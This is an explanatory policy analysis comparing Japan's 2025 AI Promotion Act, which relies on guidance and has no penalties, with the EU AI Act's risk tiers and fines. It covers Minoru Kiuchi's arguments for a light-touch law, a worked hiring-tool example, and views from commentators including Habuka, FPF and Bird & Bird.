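# Minoru Kiuchi's case for a light-touch AI law, compared with the EU AI Act

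## What Japan's AI Promotion Act and the EU AI Act each do

The AI Promotion Act is Japan's first statute on artificial intelligence. Parliament passed it on 28 May 2025 as Act No. 53 of that year. Its official title is longer and refers to promoting both the development and the use of AI-related technology. The Act commits the Japanese government to plan for AI, fund it and issue guidance on it, but companies that ignore the guidance face no fine. The EU AI Act, a regulation adopted a year earlier, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, puts duties on the companies behind the riskier ones, and sets fines for breaches of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

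The two acts are often contrasted as soft law and hard law. Soft law is guidance without legal force, such as a ministry's guidelines for business. Hard law is a rule that an authority or a court can enforce with an order, a fine or a judgment. The Japanese Act fits neither label well because it is a statute, but its practical content for companies is almost all soft. Both critics and admirers call it a light-touch law, meaning that it relies on guidance and cooperation and puts few or no enforceable duties on companies.

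Minoru Kiuchi, a former diplomat who represents a Shizuoka district in the House of Representatives, was minister for science and technology policy when the bill passed and presented it to the House on 8 April 2025, according to a profile, 日本時事新聞's *城内実日本成長戦略担当相はどんな人か* (2026). He became the first minister in charge of AI that September, according to The Science News' *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025). Kimi Onoda had succeeded him by 4 November, when she introduced herself to the government's expert panel on AI. Kiuchi is now minister for economic and fiscal policy and for growth strategy. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi kept him in those posts in her reshuffle of 17 September 2026 and gave the AI strategy post to Toshiharu Furukawa, according to her press conference, 首相官邸's *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見* (2026).

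### From study group to statute

The bill grew out of a study group that the government set up in July 2024. The group met seven times, heard from researchers and businesses, and took public comments. On 4 February 2025 it published its findings jointly with the government's AI Strategy Council in the Interim Report, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025). The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February, the House of Representatives passed it in April, and the House of Councillors passed it on 28 May. In the upper house, the Liberal Democratic Party, Komeito, the Constitutional Democratic Party, the Japan Innovation Party and the Democratic Party for the People voted in favour, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against. The Communists objected that the law might lead to AI weapons, according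 to the party-allied Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025). Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the rest on 1 September.

### How the Japanese Act works

Japan's AI Promotion Act has 28 articles, and most of them set out what the state should do (Japanese Law Translation's official bilingual text, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律*, 2025). According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only Article 7 is in substance addressed to companies. Japanese lawyers call this kind of statute a "fundamental law", meaning one that sets principles and broad policy for a field and leaves the detail to later plans, guidelines and, if necessary, further statutes.

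The AI Strategic Headquarters is the Act's central body. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. It can request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies. Article 25 also allows it to approach anyone else, including private companies, when it finds this particularly necessary, but it may only "ask" them to cooperate.

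Its main product is the AI Basic Plan, the national policy plan that Article 18 requires. The Headquarters drafts the plan, the cabinet adopts it and the prime minister publishes it. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026. Funding follows the plan and goes mostly to development. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* breaks down the draft AI budget for fiscal 2026. Of 502.7 billion yen, 455.9 billion went to building up Japan's capacity to develop AI and 1.1 billion, about 0.2 per cent, went to AI governance.

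The Act addresses risk mainly through Articles 13 and 16. Article 13 requires the government to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms. These norms probably include the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary G7 scheme for AI developers that began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The Headquarters issued the guidelines on 19 December 2025. They recommend, among other things, that companies match their precautions to the risk and manage it throughout a system's life. The guidelines also cover overseas companies, and they carry no penalties.

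Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to supervision. It directs the government to collect information on AI at home and abroad, and to analyse cases in which wrongful or poor use or development of AI has infringed citizens' rights. Based on its findings, the government must give companies and others guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures". Press accounts often call this a power to investigate, which is fair, but the article does not empower the government to enter premises, compel documents or order a product off the market.

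The AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions require the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds that necessary. They set no date for this review. One Asia Lawyers point out that the second Basic Plan, of July 2026, calls for active and continual review of the rules on AI, including the Act.

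### "Must cooperate", and the question of naming names

Article 7 of Japan's AI Promotion Act covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone who intends to use AI in business. This includes both a company training large models and a bakery with a chatbot on its website. They are all to "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act.

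The Act says that companies "must cooperate" (*kyōryoku shinakereba naranai*), but uses the weaker *tsutomeru*, "endeavor", for the cooperation of research institutions in Article 6 and of citizens in Article 8. The difference looks deliberate. In the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), a briefing on the draft bill for the government's legislation bureau, officials headed the passage on companies "duty to cooperate" and explained that they were expressly demanding cooperation because companies are the link between research and society. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data policy, blurs the distinction in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, where it describes the companies' duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", a non-binding obligation of reasonable efforts that is common in Japanese statutes. FPF cautions that it worked from a machine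 translation, which may explain the confusion.

White & Case, by contrast, write that companies must "comply with" the policies that public bodies create, which is a stronger duty than cooperating with them. Article 7 imposes a binding duty of uncertain extent. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law, but the Act provides no sanction and no procedure for compelling it to cooperate. According to the Interim Report, writing a company's responsibilities into a statute still has a certain disciplining effect at home and abroad, even without a penalty.

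In reporting the Act's passage, The Japan News said the government could disclose the names of companies that use generative AI for unscrupulous activities, and Yeni Şafak's *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025) carried a similar account from the Jiji news agency. No article of the Act contains that power. The closest wording is in Article 16, which mentions "information" and "other necessary measures". The Cabinet Office's English summary, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, makes the power look firmer than it is because it lists "announcement" where the Japanese version has *jōhō teikyō*, "provision of information".

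An official could argue that publishing an offender's name counts as informing the public. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) reported only that the government would be able to warn the public about cases of misuse. The power to name offenders is therefore an inference from the law's open-ended wording. FPF treats it as an inference too, attributing to Japanese news outlets the view that the government would probably have this authority.

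### How the EU AI Act works

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its duties take effect in stages, according to Kitahama Partners' *New "AI Act" Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the EU Entered into Force* (2025). The Act works much like product safety law. A company must determine which category its system belongs to, and that category sets the company's duties before and after the sale.

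The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. It prohibits uses in the top tier, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly for it in unrelated parts of life. A provider may sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only after assessing it against the Act's requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, so a company offering a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The Act places no specific duties on the makers of minimal-risk systems such as spam filters. Most of the compliance work falls in the high-risk tier. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for that tier, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, according to ARC WATCHING's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026).

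Rules based on how AI is used do not fit general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, because the developer cannot know what customers will do with them. The EU therefore wrote separate rules for these models. Every provider must prepare technical documentation and disclose information about the model's training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class that includes those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. Japan's Act has no such threshold, and the panels behind the Interim Report had doubts about using one because developers were already building high-performing AI that did not depend on scale.

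The EU AI Act sets higher maximum fines for more serious breaches. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited uses, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. For large companies the higher of the two figures applies, so the percentage sets the limit for a big developer.

### One hiring tool under both laws

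Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and passes the top tenth to a recruiter. The tool learned from an employer's past hires, most of them men, and it lowers women's scores.

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require a vendor to classify software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, test it, or notify anyone before selling it. The December 2025 guidelines recommend that the vendor consider the risks. The EU AI Act lists such software as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the vendor must run a risk-management process, examine its training data for bias, document how the system works, design it so that a person can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. For hiring tools, the vendor carries out that assessment itself, without an outside inspector, so much still depends on the vendor's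 honesty.

Japan's Act does not require employers to tell applicants that software is ranking them, while employers in the EU must inform applicants, follow the vendor's instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight.

If a rejected applicant in Japan suspects that the tool was biased, her remedies lie in older law. For biased hiring decisions, the Interim Report lists labour legislation, the Civil Code, the personal information law and the statute against disability discrimination, among others. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act forbids sex discrimination in recruitment and expressly allows the labour minister to publish the name of an employer that ignores an official recommendation, a kind of clause the AI Promotion Act lacks.

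The AI Promotion Act adds Article 16, which lets officials study the tool, question the vendor, advise it to retrain the system and alert other employers. The panels had flagged the improper screening of job-seekers as a concern, and Kiuchi told The Science News in 2025 that preliminary investigations into AI in recruitment had started before the Headquarters existed. A vendor that declined to answer would be in breach of Article 7 but would face no further consequences under the Act.

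Under the EU rules, the applicant could complain to the national supervisory authority and ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision. The authority could demand the vendor's documentation, order the vendor to correct the system or withdraw it from sale, and impose a fine. For a vendor with worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million.

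## Kiuchi's case for promotion and voluntary cooperation

Kiuchi observed that Japan had fallen behind other countries in AI and that its public was uneasy about the technology. He concluded that one law should both promote AI and address its risks. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi, 2025), a set of slides for the foreign press dated 30 July 2025, lists benefits such as relief from labour shortages and new drugs alongside risks such as more sophisticated crime, cyberattacks and disinformation. Kiuchi argued that Japan had to address both to make its AI industry more competitive.

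He made the same argument more briefly to the government's advisers between December 2024 and September 2025. He did not name the EU AI Act or argue against fines on any of these occasions. His July slides summarize the Interim Report and Japan's Act. The reasoning about penalties comes from the panels behind that report and from individual advisers, who also drew the comparisons with Europe.

### "The world's most AI-friendly country"

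Kiuchi's July slides carry this slogan in their subtitle, but a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had already put it on the cover of a policy paper, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), on 11 April 2024. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, credited the team with the phrase in a written statement to the advisers that December, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The party had also supplied part of the Act's design. Its first white paper, in 2023, raised the need for a new strategy and a "command centre" for AI, a role the Act gives to the AI Strategic Headquarters.

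Ministers more often used a plainer Japanese version, the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. That wording covers developers and users but leaves out other people affected by AI, such as a job applicant scored by a program. At the first meeting of the government's new expert panel, on 19 September 2025, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo asked for the slogan to include the word "trustworthy". She argued that Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European emphasis on regulation, according to the minutes (内閣府, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第１回）議事概要*, 2025).

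People working with the LDP had considered stricter law before the party settled on the slogan. In February 2024 five members of the project team's working group, including Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, wrote a draft on legal governance, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). It described how Europe, the US and China were moving to regulate the most advanced models by law, listed the EU's fines, and raised the question of whether such models needed legal regulation. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai all sat on the panels behind the Interim Report, so Kiuchi's ministry had advisers who knew the European option well.

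The Liberal Democratic Party has since changed its slogan. Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) calls for an "AI-driven nation" and for a shift in focus from the strength of regulation to the "design of trust". A month before the paper appeared, the same party panel was preparing to ask the government to consider penalties for uncooperative companies, according to the Miami Herald.

### Japan's late start

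The Cabinet Office's *AI法案 概要* (2025), a one-page summary of the bill, contains the government's figures for the lag. Private investors put about $0.7 billion into AI in Japan in 2023, which placed the country 12th in the world. They invested $67.2 billion in the US, almost a hundred times as much, $7.8 billion in China and $3.8 billion in the UK. These numbers come from Stanford University's AI Index. The summary's figures on AI use come from a survey by Japan's communications ministry, and those on opinion come from a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG.

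| | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals who use generative AI | 9% | 46% | 35% | 56% |
| Companies that use it in their work | 47% | 85% | 73% | 84% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 13% | 30% | 39% | 74% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 77% | 67% | 65% | 56% |

Kiuchi called his answer to the lag a "counter-offensive". He told the expert panel in September 2025 that Japan had started late in using, developing and investing in AI, so it should first try using AI and then build innovations of its own. Around the same time, according to The Science News, he called the coming year "extremely critical" because global competition had intensified, and asked for adequate budgets as well as a plan.

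One reason for putting use first is that organisations that use AI accumulate data, which then improves the country's ability to develop AI, as Shoji Watanabe explained in a lecture that month, *AIの現状と課題* (2025). In June, an adviser had said that US employers were already hiring fewer programmers because of generative AI, whereas Japan was short of workers, especially in the regions, and so stood to gain more than anyone from the technology.

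These figures are good evidence for promotion but weaker evidence for leaving out penalties, because Japan fell behind while it had no AI statute. Germany, which was about to come under the EU AI Act, had almost four times Japan's share of individual users. The survey predates the Act's duties, so it cannot show whether European rules harm adoption, but it does show that AI-specific regulation did not cause Japan's lag. Watanabe attributed slow development to causes such as too little investment, shortages of skilled people and training data, and Japanese caution. He attributed slow use to organisations that do not see the benefits, fear malfunctions and employ few IT staff. Another adviser told the June meeting that some projects had stalled for social reasons even where the law posed no obstacle.

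### A public that wants rules

Kiuchi treated public unease as a reason to legislate quickly. When the panels adopted the Interim Report on 4 February 2025, he told them that the public was asking for prompt legislation, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). He took the 4,557 comments on the draft report as proof of strong public interest, and promised a law that would promote innovation while addressing risks and serve as a model for the world. Shinnosuke Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a commentary by a lawyer who sat on the study group, also gives Japan's lag in AI and public unease as the government's two reasons for the bill.

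The bill's summary compares Japan with only three other countries, all of which show less demand for AI regulation. KPMG surveyed about 17,000 people in 17 countries, and the Interim Report notes that Japan was in the middle of that range, with 77% wanting regulation. Japan also had the smallest share of people with confidence in the existing rules, at 13%.

The 77% result is evidence of public support for a law, but not specifically for one without penalties. The question, as the government reports it, was whether AI needs regulation, so people who wanted heavy fines for developers and people who wanted labels on AI-generated pictures could both have said yes. The 13% result is more awkward for the government, because its approach relied on existing laws that most people did not think sufficient. Another survey in the Interim Report suggests that people wanted enforcement. Asked what they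 wanted from government, 66% of 4,000 people chose stronger legal measures against the misuse of AI and AI crime, the most popular option.

The government's answer to this has to be pieced together from its documents. Existing law punishes much of the misuse that people fear. The Interim Report cites a computer virus written with generative AI, a fraud built around an AI-generated female character, and the posting of sexual videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. The Criminal Code covered all three, and copyright law also applied to the videos. The new statute would add guidelines, investigations and public information, which would reassure people and lead them to use AI more. The Cabinet Office's minutes of 4 November 2025, from a meeting held under Kiuchi's successor, describe the Basic Plan and the guidelines as the key to dispelling unease and promoting use.

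Some evidence links oversight to AI use. The Interim Report cites a survey of 620 people who were undecided about using generative AI or did not want to use it. When asked what would change their minds, 22% chose a proper system for monitoring and auditing how people use it, and 22% chose rules on data privacy and leaks. These shares are modest, and either measure could take the form of enforceable rules.

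The government's answer therefore works better for misuse than for development. A fraudster who uses AI faces prison under existing law, but the new law has no penalty for a developer that releases a model with poor safeguards and breaks no other law.

Responses to the public consultation were similarly split. About 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 comments, roughly three-quarters of which concerned matters such as disinformation and regulation. Another 340 comments came from 38 companies and organisations, many of which asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or third-party certification. Officials added passages on retraining workers and on foreign rules for labelling AI content, among other changes, but told the panels that the report's substance was unchanged.

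Parliament broadly accepted the balance that Kiuchi proposed. 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records him telling the advisers on 2 June 2025 that debate on the bill had dealt mainly with human-centred AI, innovation policy, government use, training, and risks such as deepfakes and discrimination. The House of Representatives' Cabinet Committee (2025), in a resolution on the bill dated 24 April, told the government to weigh the benefits of adopting AI as well as minimising risk. The resolution was firmer on pornographic deepfakes, especially those made from images of children, and asked for strict policing under existing laws, more requests to websites to delete illegal material, and a study of how to make these measures more effective.

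### Voluntary effort first

The Interim Report gives the fullest reasoning for the Act's light touch. It recommends that the government respect companies' autonomy and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with a problem. Even then, officials should start with each field's existing laws. Any new restriction should protect rights that need protection, make clear what companies may and may not do, and be manageable for a start-up.

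To show how much existing law could do, the panels made a table of 14 kinds of risk and the statutes relevant to each. They found at least one statute for 13 of the risks. The table lists "none" for the other, the possibility that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks as well as a human.

The table shows which laws relate to a problem, but not how well they would remedy it. For the suicide of a person who had become absorbed in conversations with an AI, for example, the panels listed the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly directs public bodies to make prevention policy. For the carbon emissions from training AI, they listed the law on global warming.

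The Interim Report compares penalties with guidelines. Penalties let the authorities compel companies to act, so a rule is more likely to work, but they may hold back the field they cover. Because penalties affect people's rights, lawmakers also need time to define exactly what is forbidden, which makes the rules slow to adapt. Guidelines are quicker to change and do less harm to innovation, but the government may have to depend on companies' goodwill.

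The deciding factor was how Japanese companies were expected to react to regulation. The report says they are generally thought to take legal compliance very seriously, so a new regulation might make them hold back research and services more than it required. Because AI moves so fast, the resulting delay could damage Japan's competitiveness well into the future. This concern links Japan's lag to the absence of fines, but the report's only evidence for it is the companies' general reputation. That reputation would also make a duty without a penalty more effective, though companies this cautious might hesitate over one as vague as Article 7's duty to cooperate.

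In December 2024, one adviser had already given the panels a reason to doubt voluntary compliance. The adviser said that Japan had led the work on the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, yet surveys showed that few people in Japan knew of them. Under one principle, people harmed by an AI decision should be able to get an explanation and challenge the result. The adviser did not believe that Japanese employers followed this principle when they used AI in hiring, and urged ministries to inspect such uses and enforce existing laws. The adviser also noted that the EU generally bans emotion recognition at work.

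Another panel member told the same meeting that a Japanese model, different from the EU's comprehensive regulation, could help attract AI companies to the country. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired both panels, rejected the choice between hard and soft law. In the Cabinet Office's December minutes, he described the plan as possibly the most advanced system in the world because it combined flexible guidance with some power to investigate.

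The government wanted a statute because of that power. The panels reasoned that officials needed information from companies in Japan and abroad to investigate serious incidents and keep up with the technology, so a law should let officials ask for it. The Interim Report tells the government to keep studying the rules after carrying out these measures, and to consider new ones if risks emerge that the existing framework cannot handle. At the February meeting one adviser went further, saying that the state's duty to protect people's lives, property and rights can outweigh short-term innovation.

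Parliament rarely amends a statute every year, but Kiuchi told the expert panel in September that the government would revise the Basic Plan at least once a year for the time being, because the technology and its uses were spreading so fast.

### The absence of penalties as a strength

At the meeting of 2 June 2025, five days after the Act passed, an adviser not named in the minutes argued that the Act's lack of penalties could be an advantage, whereas most of its defenders treated it as an acceptable drawback. The adviser conceded that opinions differed on the law's weak enforcement. But new technology produces many cases that are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and in these, the adviser said, even authorities that can impose penalties have often become cautious about doing so. The adviser argued that without penalties, officials can raise and investigate problems early, and companies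 can do the same with less fear.

The adviser wanted the AI Strategic Headquarters to take an active role in problems that cut across several laws, where no single ministry finds it easy to act. A biased hiring tool, for example, could raise questions of labour, privacy and discrimination law at once, with no ministry clearly responsible for all of them. The adviser also wanted it to be active in grey areas of current law and in fields where the state has usually left people to settle disputes through civil claims. Matsuo repeated the point in his summing-up, asking both government and companies to make use of "the strength of having no penalties".

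The adviser also drew on experience with data protection, saying that amending the personal information law takes enormous effort and that a change that needs several years to take effect may by then address an old problem. The adviser added that Europe was showing signs of retreating from excessive regulation and the US was divided between federal and state policy, while Japan had kept to one course. Japan should learn from other countries' enforcement and lawsuits involving companies such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, the adviser said, treating some as examples to follow and others as examples to avoid.

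This argument is plausible about officials' incentives, though the adviser gave no example of an authority that had held back. It is less convincing about companies. A vendor that admits its hiring tool is biased could still lose customers and face lawsuits from rejected applicants, so a company with something to hide has a strong reason to stay silent. The argument works best for companies that are unsure of the rules and want guidance.

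Officials had already begun to work this way with the inquiry into AI in recruitment. Kiuchi said in 2025 that they had also started a preliminary investigation of sexual deepfakes, a subject raised in the parliamentary debate.

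## How commentators compared the Japanese, EU and US approaches

Most comparisons of the Japanese and European laws focus on when AI systems are checked for problems, though commentators disagree about how much the timing matters. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, officials can look into a biased hiring tool once employers are using it, while people who favour binding rules want the vendor to find the bias before the first sale.

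### The case for binding rules

The preamble to the EU AI Act refers to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Bird & Bird's *Japan's New AI Act*, by the firm's lawyers Nils Lölfing in Germany and Aya Saito in Japan, traces the EU Act's form to the EU's constitutional commitment to those values and its tradition of writing detailed common rules for the single market. On this view, a company should deal with a foreseeable harm before it sells the product, because the people affected may be unable to do much about it later, as when a job applicant cannot complain because she never learns that software marked her down.

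One respondent to the Japanese government's consultation on the draft Interim Report wrote that Japan lacks America's habit of litigation, so people may give up when AI infringes their copyright or likeness because they cannot afford to sue. The Cabinet Office published the comment in its consultation results, alongside the final report, in February 2025.

Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how the EU and Japanese approaches differ legally in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*. EU authorities can act against a company for skipping a required process, such as managing risks or keeping technical documentation. Japan's guidelines for business recommend largely the same processes, but a company that ignores them has not necessarily broken any law, and enforcement depends on whether harm has followed.

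Supporters of binding rules also argue that companies benefit from knowing their duties in advance. Bird & Bird's lawyers think this certainty is especially useful to cautious organisations and heavily regulated industries. They warn that Japan's broad principles could leave companies unsure how to comply, and that this uncertainty might itself hold back innovation. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation that opposed penalties, told the government that companies found it hard to tell which uses of AI were improper. It added that start-ups with few staff might struggle to work out how to follow soft law.

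Another argument is that a company that spends money on safety can lose business to one that does not. SoftBank raised a version of this in the consultation. It warned that some foreign providers would weigh the risk of penalties against their profits and move into legal grey areas, and that Japan's own AI industry might not survive if the government let them. SoftBank wanted the same rules for domestic and foreign companies, but it supported relying on existing law and did not ask for a copy of the EU AI Act. Voluntary guidelines do little to address its complaint, because a provider that ignores them faces no penalty.

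Detailed rules are hard to keep up to date, and Bird & Bird's lawyers give ChatGPT as an example. Its release in late 2022 forced EU legislators to add a category, general-purpose models, to a bill they were already debating. Japanese officials can revise guidelines much faster. Badly drafted rules can also obstruct safety work. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a Japanese public research body, pointed out that its researchers have to build misbehaving AI and attack existing models to study their weaknesses.

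Bird & Bird's lawyers conclude that the Japanese and EU approaches are "more complementary than contradictory". The EU also funds AI research and start-ups, and Japan's guidelines also ask companies to match precautions to risk. The lawyers advise multinationals to meet the EU's requirements first and then adapt to Japanese guidance. This is sensible for a company that sells in both places, and its Japanese customers may benefit from the European checks. But the advice doesn't help people affected by a tool whose vendor sells only in Japan.

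### South Korea's middle course

South Korea passed its AI Framework Act on 26 December 2024, to take effect on 22 January 2026. FPF places it between the Japanese and European laws. Like Japan's Act, it commits the government to promoting AI through a national plan, which the science ministry must draw up every three years. It also puts binding duties on companies according to risk, as the EU AI Act does, but it bans no uses outright.

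South Korea's duties focus on "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and public services. Companies must run a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users and ensure human oversight. Providers of generative AI must tell people they are dealing with a machine. The science ministry can investigate companies, order them to correct problems and fine them. The law also applies to companies outside South Korea.

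South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $21,000, whereas the EU's highest fixed maximum is more than 1,700 times as much. A large developer would barely notice the Korean fine, so the law must rely mostly on the ministry's orders and on companies' reluctance to break a clear legal duty. South Korea therefore offers Japan a model, often overlooked in Japan's own debate, for making duties binding without threatening companies with ruinous fines.

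FPF finds that all three laws share broad aims such as transparency, fairness and safety, and differ mainly in their methods. It says developers may move to countries with lighter rules, but customers may also come to want "EU-compliant" AI as a mark of trustworthiness. It adds that data, computing power and talent also affect where companies invest, so it is hard to attribute those decisions to any one law.

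### Whether the Act is toothless

FPF concedes that Japan's Act "may appear toothless" beside the EU's fines, but argues that being publicly identified as irresponsible could seriously damage a company in a business culture that values reputation highly. Habuka adds that companies still face penalties under other laws, including those on personal information, copyright and product safety. Habuka's argument is stronger, because FPF's depends on the government naming offenders, a power that is only inferred from Article 16.

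Josh Lee, FPF's managing director for Asia-Pacific, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Japanese authorities often treat administrative penalties as a last resort, as they have with the personal information law. Policymakers may therefore believe that guidance will get most companies to comply. In the same article, Seth Hays, managing director of APAC GATES, said that the drafters deliberately left out an enforcement mechanism to avoid deterring investment, and that the Act allows the government to develop one later.

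Some evidence suggests that Japanese guidance has more force than its legal form implies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classes none of Japan's five AI instruments as hard law, but it found that every positive provision of the 2026 government procurement guideline read like a requirement. A Japanese interviewee said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through sourcing, bidding and procurement. This is one person's account, and it applies best to companies that want government contracts or supply companies that do. A foreign developer selling subscriptions to Japanese consumers has much less to lose by ignoring the guidance.

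In a review for the journal *Risk Sciences*, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo also argue that voluntary guidelines can effectively constrain companies in Japan, because ministries have long steered companies by recommendation and work closely with organised business. Yokoyama says that what Japan stood to lose by not using AI was a more urgent problem than the risks of using it. The journal's publisher, KeAi Publishing, summarises the review in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (October 2026).

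Wang and Yokoyama also argue that promotion lowers the cost of trying AI but does not give smaller companies the capital, technical staff or managerial authority to rebuild their systems around it. They caution that voluntary compliance offers weak protection against rare events with severe consequences. This is a serious weakness, because reputation restrains companies that depend on repeated dealings, but a developer with a spotless record could still cause a disaster.

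They also warn that writing promotion into a statute could make later regulation harder, although the yearly revision of the AI Basic Plan leaves room to adjust. That danger now looks smaller, because less than six weeks after the publisher's summary appeared, Nippon.com reported that the government would add penalties to the Act (*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026).

Some proposals stop short of fines. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (2026) suggests that Japan add standardised reporting, certification schemes and incentives for compliance. Respondents to the consultation had already disagreed about certification. Amazon said that AI auditing lacked agreed standards and a body to guarantee audit quality, and the legal services company Bengo4.com opposed a certification scheme. SoftBank and the Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA)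 wanted one soon. NAFCA argued that developers who respect creators' rights currently have no way to prove it.

### Why Japan dropped its stricter plans

Japan had itself been moving towards regulating the largest models, first in the governing party's draft of February 2024 and then in a May 2024 white paper from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team, according to Habuka in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. By February 2025, the Interim Report had rejected singling out large models.

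Habuka attributes the change partly to the difficulty of the subject, since AI risks are complex and nobody can yet assess the safety of advanced models well, and partly to politics. US voters re-elected Donald Trump, who repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and European leaders began to worry that their own rules had gone too far. In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation harder to pass. In *Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a short analysis for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Dogan Kosterit (2025) likewise links the shift to a growing belief among major countries that strict regulation hindered innovation.

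These accounts complicate the government's reasoning. The Interim Report based much of its case on Japanese companies' caution about the law, but those companies were presumably just as cautious in early 2024, when the party and officials leaned towards regulation. If Habuka is right, circumstances had since changed more than the companies' attitudes.

The low-cost Chinese model DeepSeek, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had little influence because the panels had already published their draft. Members of parliament did object that it described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba replied that the government was preparing a law under which it would first give guidance, then take stronger measures if that was not enough. The Act provides for guidance but refers to any stronger step only as "other necessary measures".

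Habuka considers the lighter approach reasonable, arguing that AI mostly amplifies existing risks. But Habuka also warned that officials could end up punishing honesty if companies that hand over information are criticized for what it reveals while those that refuse escape scrutiny. The Act does not remove that danger, since it gives officials no power to make the companies that refuse answer.

### Which American approach

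Comparisons with "the US" can refer to federal policy or to state law, which differ greatly. Congress had enacted no law giving federal authorities broad power over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Federal policy has relied heavily on executive orders and voluntary guidance, notably the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). States, however, have passed binding laws. Colorado's 2024 law, as first enacted, required developers and users of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

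Most of the commentators were referring to federal policy when they discussed the US. In a later paper, Habuka compares Japan with the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 and finds that both countries prefer to regulate AI sector by sector under existing law, but sees their aims as the main difference. The US plan seeks technological dominance and would remove references to diversity and climate change from the NIST framework, whereas Japan wants countries with different values to be able to work under compatible rules. Dogan Kosterit refers to Biden's executive order, and the publisher's summary of Wang and Yokoyama's review describes US policy as orders and agency guidance that change with each administration.

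Companies responding to Japan's consultation referred to both federal and state policy in the US. Workday, which makes software for managing staff, recommended the voluntary NIST framework. Salesforce cited the Colorado and EU laws as examples of incident reporting, and argued that the definition of an AI incident was still unsettled. Japan's Act looks ordinary beside US federal policy but very light beside Colorado's law.

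### Criticism and support within Japan

The EU AI Act excludes military systems, as FPF notes, so a law based on it would not have addressed the Communist Party's objection about AI weapons.

Members of the public made the more direct case for European-style rules. Of the 4,217 comments they sent to the consultation, 975 dealt with the choice between existing laws and soft law, more than any other subject. Many commenters wanted penalties, compulsory disclosure of training data, or watermarks on AI-generated images. One proposed that Japan aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI instead of the easiest place to develop it. People who answer consultations tend to hold strong views, so these numbers do not measure public opinion.

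Officials responded to the calls for penalties by adding examples of AI crimes that existing law had already covered. They also added a passage on guidelines under which developers would reduce improper output and share information about risks. They replied to most other comments by saying they would note them for future policy.

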